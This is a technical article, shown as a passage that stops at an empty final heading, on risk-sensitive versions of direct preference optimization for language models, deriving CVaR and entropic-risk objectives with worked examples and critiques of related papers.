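# Risk-sensitive variants of direct preference optimization

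## Direct preference optimization and measures of tail risk

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response was preferred by a person or by a model used in place of one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then have the language model generate new responses and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces these steps with a single loss function, which developers minimise on the stored comparisons much as they would train a classifier. Many variants have followed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*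 (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into a taxonomy with four branches.

DPO and RLHF both aim at a high average reward. An average weights each response by its probability, so a model that usually answers very well but on rare occasions does serious damage can score the same as one that is always decent. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make the same criticism of methods that optimise expected preferences, noting that two policies can have similar win rates but very different worst cases. Mathematicians in finance have worked on this problem for decades and have a range of risk measures for it. Risk-sensitive variants of DPO use these measures or related ideas, such as preparing for the worst plausible dataset or adding a penalty on harmful responses.

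### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Researchers call such a rule for generating text a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A training example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.

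To get from choices to scores, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

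Under the Bradley-Terry model, which standard direct preference optimization uses, the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-reward response depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, 73 per cent at a gap of 1, 95 per cent at 3, 99.3 per cent at 5 and 99.995 per cent at 10. Beyond that, the curve is so flat that no realistic number of labels could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100. Annotators' choices under this model therefore provide plenty of information about which of two responses is worse, but almost none about whether the worse one is bad or catastrophic.

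The model also does not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 7 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, a property that DPO depends on.

### Deriving the standard loss

The derivation begins with the objective that RLHF uses:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

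Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts, usually one already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

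For a single prompt, write the KL term as an average and gather everything under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator becomes a proper probability distribution after division by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Call that distribution $\pi_r$. The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_r$. So the optimum is

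$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO avoids it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

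The logarithm on the right is the log-ratio of the response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded labels, gives the standard DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

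An example with two possible responses shows the cancellation. Let the reference policy give them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, let their rewards be 0 and 1, and set $\beta=0.25$. The unnormalised weights are 0.9 and $0.1\times e^{4}=5.46$, so $Z=6.36$ and the optimal probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. The log-ratio of optimal to reference probability, multiplied by $\beta$, is −0.46 for the first response and 0.54 for the second. Both values are 0.46 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

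The implied reward is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal. It equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus any term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model can be written this way, so the change of variables excludes none of them.

DPO's gradient weights each preference pair in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implied reward. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of about 0.05, and one that it orders wrongly by the same margin gets about 0.95. Standard DPO therefore already gives more weight to the pairs on which the model does badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

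The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, which has a drawback. When the model equals the reference policy, the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that training can almost always lower this loss by moving the model away from the reference policy, even on prompts where that policy was already ideal.

The optimal policy suppresses bad responses more strongly, in one respect, than "average reward" suggests. At $\beta=1$, if a response's reward is 10 lower than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000. Rare catastrophic responses should therefore almost disappear if the implied reward captures how bad they are and training reaches the optimum for such responses. Neither condition is safe to assume with a finite set of pairs and labels that saturate. A risk-averse objective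 changes both the optimal policy and the reward implied by it, but the problem is easiest to see when the objective is average reward.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose that policy A always gives answers worth 0.9. In 999 cases out of 1,000, policy B gives an answer worth 1, and in the remaining case it gives a catastrophic answer worth −99. B's mean reward is $0.999\times 1+0.001\times(-99)=0.9$, the same as A's, and it would be higher than A's if B's good answers were worth 1.01.

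A low quantile of the reward, which the finance literature calls value at risk (VaR), can miss rare catastrophes. VaR is the reward below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes falls. At $\alpha=0.01$, using it makes the problem worse, because B's catastrophes make up only a tenth of its worst 1 per cent of outcomes. B's VaR is therefore 1, higher than A's 0.9.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the mean over the whole worst fraction instead. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write it as an average of quantiles:

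$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du .$$

For B at $\alpha=0.01$, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of −99 with probability 0.001 and 1 with probability 0.009, so CVaR is $(-0.099+0.009)/0.01=-9$. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst possible outcome as $\alpha$ shrinks.

A second formula for the same quantity is handier for training, because it needs no sorting of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found it for losses; for rewards it reads

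$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z)^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The best threshold $\eta$ for policy B is 1, and the formula returns $1-100\times0.001\times100=-9$ as before.

Entropic risk works without a cut-off. It passes every reward through an exponential that magnifies low values, averages, and converts the result back to the scale of the reward:

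$$\mathrm{Ent}_\kappa(R)=-\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa R}\big],\qquad \kappa>0 .$$

A small $\kappa$ gives nearly the mean, a large one nearly the worst case. Policy A never varies, so all these measures put it at 0.9. B's values depend heavily on the setting:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.9 | −9 |
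| CVaR, $\alpha=0.001$ | 0.9 | −99 |
| Entropic risk, $\kappa=0.01$ | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Entropic risk, $\kappa=0.05$ | 0.9 | −1.75 |
| Entropic risk, $\kappa=0.1$ | 0.9 | −30.4 |

The level $\alpha$ is a share of outcomes, but $\kappa$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the same $\kappa$ expresses a much stronger aversion to risk. A tenfold change in $\kappa$ is enough to shift the measure from giving B's catastrophe almost no weight to giving it almost all the weight. Marthe and colleagues cite the difficulty of setting $\kappa$ as one reason practitioners prefer VaR and CVaR.

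They also use entropic risk as a stand-in for CVaR, since $\mathrm{Ent}_\kappa(R)+\frac1\kappa\log\alpha$ is a lower bound on $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$ for every $\kappa$. The bound can be very loose. For policy B at $\alpha=0.01$, the best choice of $\kappa$ gives about −74, while the true value is −9. Policy B is an unfavourable case for the bound because it has a single rare and extreme outcome.

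From here on, higher reward is better, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and the aim is to maximise both CVaR and entropic risk. A smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $\kappa$ means more caution. Papers differ on all of these conventions. Rockafellar and Uryasev measured losses, and their usual confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to $\alpha$ of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Marthe and colleagues use rewards but make the entropic parameter negative for a cautious decision-maker.

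Conventions can also clash within one paper. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines CVaR for costs, with a factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, and a few lines later defines entropic risk with the exponent that suits rewards. The definition in Horwitz and colleagues requires a measure that never rises when the payoff rises but goes up by $c$ when $c$ is added to the payoff. No measure can do both, although their worked example takes the lower tail of a payoff. A reader who copies a value of $\alpha$ from one paper into another's formula may average over the best 95 per cent of outcomes instead of the worst 5 per cent.

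### Static and nested measures

A static risk measure applies once, to the reward of the finished response. A nested one applies again at every token, working backwards from the end. The value of a finished response is its reward, and the value of an unfinished one is the risk measure of its value after the next token:

$$V(x,y_{<t})=\rho_{\,y_t\sim\pi}\big(V(x,y_{<t},y_t)\big).$$

The two procedures agree when $\rho$ is the ordinary mean, because an average of averages is the overall average, but not when $\rho$ is CVaR. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024), a study of risk-averse learning from preferences, gives a small decision problem in which two policies have identical reward distributions but different nested CVaR. Responses of two tokens are enough to reproduce this effect.

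Let a harmful response be worth 0 and a good one 10, and take $\alpha=0.2$. Under policy E, the first token determines the outcome, making the response harmful with probability 0.1 and good otherwise. Under policy F, the first token leads with probability 0.2 to a response that the second token makes harmful half the time, and all other responses are good. Both policies produce harmful responses in 10 per cent of cases. For each policy, the worst fifth of outcomes is half harmful and half good, so static CVaR is 5 for both.

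Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the second token. Under E, the value after the first token is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9, so nested CVaR for E is 5. Under F, half of the continuations of a doubtful opening are harmful, which is more than the worst fifth, so the value of a doubtful opening is 0. Doubtful openings make up exactly the worst fifth of first tokens, so nested CVaR for F is 0.

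The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. If the chance of harm after F's doubtful opening falls from 0.5 to 0.4, F does harm in 8 per cent of cases, less often than E. Its static CVaR rises to 6, but its nested CVaR stays at 0. Maximising the nested measure would therefore favour E, which does harm more often. This happens because the nested measure compounds the tail at each step. The worst fifth of the worst fifth is 4 per cent of all responses, and over hundreds of tokens the same $\alpha$ can bring a nested measure close to the worst case.

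Static CVaR has its own weakness, time inconsistency, which *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) illustrates with an example. In the two-token setting, if we change the original F so that a doubtful opening is always followed by a response worth 1, CVaR after that opening rises from 0 to 1, and CVaR after any other opening stays the same. Yet the policy's static CVaR drops from 5 to 1. The choices that look best at each token may not make up the policy that looked best at the start, so the usual step-by-step methods of reinforcement learning fail for static CVaR unless they track extra information.

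Entropic risk avoids this dilemma because its nested and static forms are equal. The inner step produces $-\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\kappa R}\mid y_1]$. The outer step multiplies this by $-\kappa$ and takes the exponential, which undoes the logarithm, then averages over $y_1$, which leaves the static formula. At $\kappa=0.5$, policies E and F (F with its original 10 per cent of harm) both come to 4.49 in either form. The survey *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports a theorem that, among convex dynamic measures that take every possible loss into account, only entropic risk with a constant parameter both depends on the reward distribution alone and is consistent over time. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two time steps are enough for this result.

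Beiglböck and colleagues do not see the result as a reason to reject nested CVaR. They consider the time at which uncertainty resolves to be part of a financial risk, so a measure may reasonably depend on it. This argument is weaker for written answers. The user reads the finished text, so the point during sampling at which it became harmful does not affect the damage unless a monitor can interrupt the model partway. The case for nested measures in language models is mostly computational. Zhao and colleagues note that nested measures permit step-by-step methods but are hard to interpret, whereas static measures are easier to interpret but do not permit those methods.

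### Offline data and what can be uncertain

DPO is an offline method, which means it learns from a fixed set of responses collected before training. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure samples the response pairs from the reference policy, though developers often reuse public datasets whose responses come from other models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that online methods, which sample from the current model during training, often do better, but they still consider the offline setting worth studying.

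The distinction matters for rare harms. If the reference policy produces a catastrophic answer once in 1,000 samples, about one pair in 500 will contain one. The trained model may also produce catastrophic answers that appear in no pair.

The derivation of DPO involves two averages. The RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy produces, $y\sim\pi$, and the final loss averages over recorded pairs, $(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D$. A risk measure can replace either average, with quite different results, and can also be applied to other sources of uncertainty. Horwitz and colleagues use separate risk measures for prompts, response pairs, groups of annotators or types of harm, and opposing policies.

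In the example of A and B, the uncertainty is about the policy's output. The prompt is fixed, and random sampling determines whether the policy gives a good answer or a catastrophic one. Risk aversion here applies to the distribution of outputs for that prompt.

Tail risk can also come from variation between prompts, since a model may be reliable on nearly all prompts and dangerous on a few. Measuring this risk requires rewards that are comparable between prompts. Bradley-Terry labels do not provide them, because they determine each prompt's rewards only up to an additive constant. Within one prompt, the constant shifts the CVaR of every policy equally, so it does not affect how policies compare. When rewards are pooled across prompts, the constants can change which responses fall in the worst 1 per cent.

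Labels vary with the annotator. Horwitz and colleagues observe that a response that some people strongly like and others strongly dislike can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. Zhao and colleagues worry in particular about responses that harm only a minority of users.

Finally, risk can be measured over training pairs. A method can put extra weight on the pairs with the highest loss, which amounts to taking the CVaR of the loss over the dataset. This guards against fitting part of the data badly. A pair has a high loss when the model ranks its two responses against the label. That may happen because the model favours a dangerous answer, or because an annotator mislabelled a pair of harmless ones.

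## The policy and reward implied by a risk-averse objective

Deriving DPO means solving for the best policy, expressing the reward through it, and cancelling the constant for each prompt. The first step is easy because mean reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. To see what risk aversion changes, replace the mean with a static risk measure $\rho$ over whole responses to one prompt, and leave the KL penalty as it was:

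$$\max_\pi\;\rho_{\,y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

### The CVaR optimum

For CVaR, the threshold formula turns this into a joint problem over the policy and a number $\eta$:

$$\max_\pi\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(\eta-r)^+\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Both operations are maximisations, so their order does not matter. With $\eta$ held fixed, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with the reward $\eta-(\eta-r)^+/\alpha$ in place of $r$, and the standard solution applies:

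$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\eta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\eta-r(x,y))^+}{\alpha\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z_\eta$ is the average of the exponential under the reference policy. Putting this policy back into the objective leaves a function of the threshold alone, $F(\eta)=\eta+\beta\log Z_\eta$. The best threshold maximises $F$, and the policy for that threshold is the CVaR optimum.

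This solution has already been published for image and molecule generators. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) derives it for rewards. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) derives the equivalent for costs, and for any weighted average of the mean and CVaR.

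For responses with reward above the threshold $\eta$, the exponent is zero, so the optimal policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, $1/Z_\eta$, no matter how far the reward exceeds $\eta$. Below the threshold, the policy depends on reward as if $\beta$ were reduced to $\alpha\beta$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer worth 1, an excellent answer worth 2 and a harmful one worth −3. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, and $\beta=1$. Maximising the mean multiplies these probabilities by $e^{1}$, $e^{2}$ and $e^{-3}$, which gives 0.455, 0.545 and 0.00024 after normalising. For CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, the best threshold is 1. Only the harmful response is worth less than this, so its weight is multiplied by $e^{-(1+3)/0.1}=e^{-40}$. The other two keep their reference weights, and normalising gives 0.694, 0.306 and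 about $10^{-19}$.

The ordinary objective already cuts the probability of the harmful response from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4,000. CVaR removes nearly all of what is left, but it lowers mean reward from 1.54 to 1.31 because it no longer favours the excellent answer over the plain one. A developer could also suppress the harmful response by keeping the mean objective and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1. Its probability would then fall to about $10^{-23}$, but the excellent answer would take 99.99 per cent of the output. CVaR suppresses the harmful response while leaving the other responses in the same proportions as in the reference distribution.

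The method seems to work when a reward function is available. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion against ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences between pictures. With $\alpha=0.2$, the mean score of the worst fifth of images was −0.306, against −0.370 for fine-tuning on mean reward with the same computing budget, and the overall means were nearly equal (0.850 and 0.852). Liang and Yu steered the same generator during sampling, without retraining it. On a reward for how well a picture compresses, the tail average for the prompt "cat" rose from −89.7 to −78.4. The overall mean also rose, though they note that the CVaR objective does not guarantee this. Both teams had a function that could score any image, whereas DPO has none and must derive the reward from the policy.

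### Why the CVaR optimum cannot be inverted

Write $s(y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a response. At the CVaR optimum,

$$s(y)=-\frac{(\eta-r(x,y))^+}{\alpha\beta}-\log Z_\eta .$$

The term $\log Z_\eta$ still cancels between two responses to the same prompt. What remains depends on where the two rewards lie:

| Position of the pair | What $\alpha\beta\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$ equals |
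|---|---|
| Both below $\eta$ | $r(y_w)-r(y_l)$, the true gap |
| Preferred above, dispreferred below | $\eta-r(y_l)$, which is at most the true gap |
| Both above $\eta$ | 0, whatever the true gap |

In the example, the plain and excellent answers have the same log-ratio, $\log(1/0.98)=0.02$. Their rewards differ by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators prefer the excellent answer 73 per cent of the time. An implied reward computed from the log-ratios would predict 50 per cent. The log-ratios of the excellent and harmful answers differ by 40. Multiplying by $\alpha\beta=0.1$ gives an implied reward gap of 4, while the true gap is 5.

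DPO needs a formula for the reward in terms of the policy, and none exists for responses above the threshold. More data would not help, because the policy does not determine the rewards of those responses. Using the first row of the table for every pair would give standard DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $\alpha\beta$, which weakens the penalty but adds no risk aversion.

In standard DPO, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for some reward, but this does not hold for CVaR. The best threshold $\eta$ is a quantile of the optimal policy's own rewards, so at most a share $\alpha$ of its output has a reward strictly below $\eta$. At least $1-\alpha$ of the output, or 99 per cent at $\alpha=0.01$, must therefore consist of responses with exactly the same log-ratio. A language model trained by gradient descent will practically never meet this condition, so almost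 no policy reached in training is the CVaR optimum for any reward.

Adding some of the mean to the objective, as Liang and Yu do, partly fixes this. If CVaR has weight $w$ and the mean $1-w$, the log-ratio rises with slope $(1-w)/\beta$ above the threshold and $(1-w+w/\alpha)/\beta$ below it, so a higher reward always means a higher log-ratio. With $w=0.5$, the three probabilities become 0.579, 0.421 and about $5\times10^{-12}$. The log-ratios of the plain and excellent answers differ by 0.5, and dividing this by the slope gives the true reward gap of 1. But choosing the right slope for the loss requires knowing which side of the threshold each response is on. That depends on $\eta$ and $Z_\eta$, which vary from prompt to prompt and cannot be determined from a single pair.

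### The entropic optimum

Entropic risk has no flat region, so it looks more promising. The objective is

$$-\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{-\kappa r}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let $M=\mathbb E_\pi[e^{-\kappa r}]$. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response, with a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the total at 1, gives

$$-\frac{e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}}{\kappa M}-\beta\big(s(y)+1\big)-\mu=0,$$

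and therefore

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1C\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}}{\kappa\beta M}\Big).$$

The optimal policy must satisfy this equation, but the equation does not give it in closed form, because $M$ on the right is an average over the policy on the left. In the three-response example with $\kappa=1$, repeated substitution converges to $M=0.244$ and probabilities of 0.466, 0.534 and about $10^{-37}$. The entropic policy stays close to the ordinary optimum on the two harmless answers but gives the harmful one a far lower probability.

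To invert the condition, set $c=-\log C$ and rearrange to $e^{-\kappa r}=\kappa\beta M\,(c-s(y))$. Averaging both sides over the policy determines $c$. The left side averages to $M$, and the average log-ratio is by definition the KL divergence, so $c=\mathrm{KL}+1/(\kappa\beta)$. Taking logarithms and subtracting then gives the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs:

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\frac1\kappa\log\frac{\tfrac{1}{\kappa\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(x)-s(y_l)}{\tfrac{1}{\kappa\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(x)-s(y_w)} .$$

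The formula agrees with the example. There, $\mathrm{KL}(x)=0.132$ and the log-ratios of the plain and excellent answers are −0.378 and 0.576, so the formula gives $\log(1.509/0.555)=1.00$. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the right side becomes $\beta(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$, which is standard DPO.

So the reward can be recovered, and $M$ cancels, but the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies remains as a constant for each prompt. This divergence is an average over all the responses the current model could generate, so it cannot be computed from a stored pair. Methods that optimise objectives of this kind therefore sample during training. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, observe that the entropic gradient for their robots requires new data after every update. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs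 via Non-Linear GRPO*, treat the more general case of objectives that are not linear in the policy. At each step they replace the reward with the derivative of the objective at the current policy, which they estimate from eight new responses per prompt.

An offline approximation could set $\mathrm{KL}(x)$ to the same value for all prompts. The loss would then apply the same increasing function to both probability ratios and compare the results, much like the losses that Hu and colleagues study. They found that standard DPO moves the model away from the reference policy even where that policy was ideal, and the approximation would probably share this drawback. Its log-ratios would also have to spread out exponentially as the reward gap grows, because a gap in reward corresponds to a ratio of the two terms in the formula. Between the plain and harmful answers, a reward gap of 4 requires a log-ratio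 gap of about 81, compared with 4 in standard DPO with $\beta=1$.

### Several local optima

Standard RLHF has one optimum for each prompt because its objective, a linear reward term minus a convex penalty, is concave. Replacing the reward term with CVaR or entropic risk removes this guarantee, because both are convex in the policy. CVaR is convex because it is a maximum over $\eta$ of functions that are linear in the policy, and entropic risk is convex because it is minus the logarithm of a linear function. The objective is then one convex function minus another, which can have several peaks.

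Lower-tail CVaR is not concave in the model's distribution, although *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) classes it as concave. A policy that always gives the plain answer has a CVaR of 1, and one that always gives the excellent answer has a CVaR of 2. If CVaR were concave, an even mixture of the two would have a CVaR of at least 1.5. But at $\alpha=0.1$ the worst tenth of the mixture consists entirely of plain answers, so its CVaR is 1.

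In the three-response example, $F(\eta)$ has a peak of 0.980 at $\eta=1$, drops to 0.203 near $\eta=1.30$, and climbs to a second peak of 0.796 at $\eta=2$. The policy at the second peak gives the excellent answer 99.99 per cent of the time and has a CVaR of almost 2, but its KL penalty is about 1.2. Moving gradually from the first policy to the second raises the KL penalty early on but does not raise the CVaR until plain answers make up less than a tenth of the output. A training method that takes small steps could therefore stop at either policy.

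This contradicts a theorem in Wang and colleagues, who state that $F$ is strictly concave for the lower tail and that gradient methods will reliably find the best threshold. When $\eta$ rises, responses already below the threshold lose probability, which bends $F$ upwards, and new responses cross the threshold, which bends it downwards. Their proof omits the second effect and gives the first the wrong sign. They assume a continuous distribution of rewards, but both peaks would remain if each of the three rewards were spread over a very narrow range. Their result for the upper tail, which they use to search for unusually good molecules, holds.

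Liang and Yu correctly conclude, with a proof, that the threshold problem is not convex in general. They need convexity because they minimise costs. It fails, for instance, whenever the reference model's costs form two groups with a gap between them, as they would for a model whose answers are nearly all fine and occasionally terrible. They also show that the problem is well behaved if the reference density is log-concave and the cost is convex and bounded, but this condition has no obvious counterpart for text.

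With a known reward the difficulty is minor, since anyone can score a batch of reference samples and try many values of $\eta$. It is more serious for a method that updates the policy directly. The entropic objective has a single peak in the example at $\kappa=1$, but two at $\kappa=10$:

| Objective ($\beta=1$) | Plain (1) | Excellent (2) | Harmful (−3) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.22 |
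| Mean | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.00024 | 1.54 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$, best | 0.694 | 0.306 | $10^{-19}$ | 1.31 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$, second peak | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | below $10^{-20}$ | 2.00 |
| Entropic, $\kappa=1$ | 0.466 | 0.534 | $10^{-37}$ | 1.53 |
| Entropic, $\kappa=10$, best | 0.661 | 0.339 | practically 0 | 1.34 |
| Entropic, $\kappa=10$, second peak | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 0 | 2.00 |

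Takakura and colleagues prove that their sampling method converges to the best policy when the objective is concave, and say that it can also be run on non-concave objectives. The risk-averse objectives here are not concave, so the convergence guarantee does not cover them.

### Other ways to place the penalty

Some published methods put the KL penalty inside the risk measure. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one language model that accepts the risk level $\alpha$ as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it should be. For each prompt they maximise the CVaR of a regularised reward,

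$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} ,$$

an objective that they attribute to earlier work on *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025).

The exact optimum of this objective is the risk-neutral policy $\pi_r$ for every value of $\alpha$. The CVaR of $G$ never exceeds its mean, and that mean is the ordinary RLHF objective, whose maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Under $\pi_r$, $G$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, so its CVaR also reaches this maximum. In the example, the log-ratio of the harmful answer under $\pi_r$ is −4.40, so its regularised reward is $-3+4.40=1.40$, the same as for the other two answers.

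The same argument applies to entropic risk and to any other measure that never exceeds the mean and leaves constants unchanged. Liu and colleagues report that their model responds to the chosen risk level. If so, the response comes from the limits of the model or its training, since the objective has the same solution at every level. Because real models and training have such limits, a method that emphasizes bad samples may still help, but $\alpha$ then controls the course of training and not the policy that exact training would reach.

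Another option is to change the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order $a$,

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{a}\Big],$$

approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1. Research on control has paired it, or the related Rényi entropy, with exponential risk for some time. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) gives a unique optimal policy in explicit form for risk-sensitive control with a Rényi entropy penalty.

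For a single response the calculation is short. Choose the order $a=1/(1+\kappa\beta)$ and maximise entropic risk minus $\beta D_a$. Hölder's inequality shows that the objective cannot exceed $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, and that exactly one policy reaches this bound:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\Big(\frac1\beta+\kappa\Big)r(x,y)\Big).$$

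The DPO inversion works here, and the prompt constant cancels. But the policy is the standard optimum with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/(1+\kappa\beta)$, so the loss is standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$. With $\kappa=\beta=1$, the three probabilities are 0.235, 0.765 and 0.000002. The harmful answer becomes rarer and the policy moves further towards the excellent one, as it would for a risk-neutral developer who cared less about staying near the reference policy.

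*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in control problems, where risk aversion weakens the penalty on control and the controller may intervene more strongly. Both works recover ordinary KL-regularised control when risk sensitivity goes to zero. Neither provides a closed form for a static risk measure with a KL penalty outside it, which a risk-averse DPO would need. Zhang and colleagues obtain their closed form by applying a nested risk measure token by token.

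### What pairwise labels leave open

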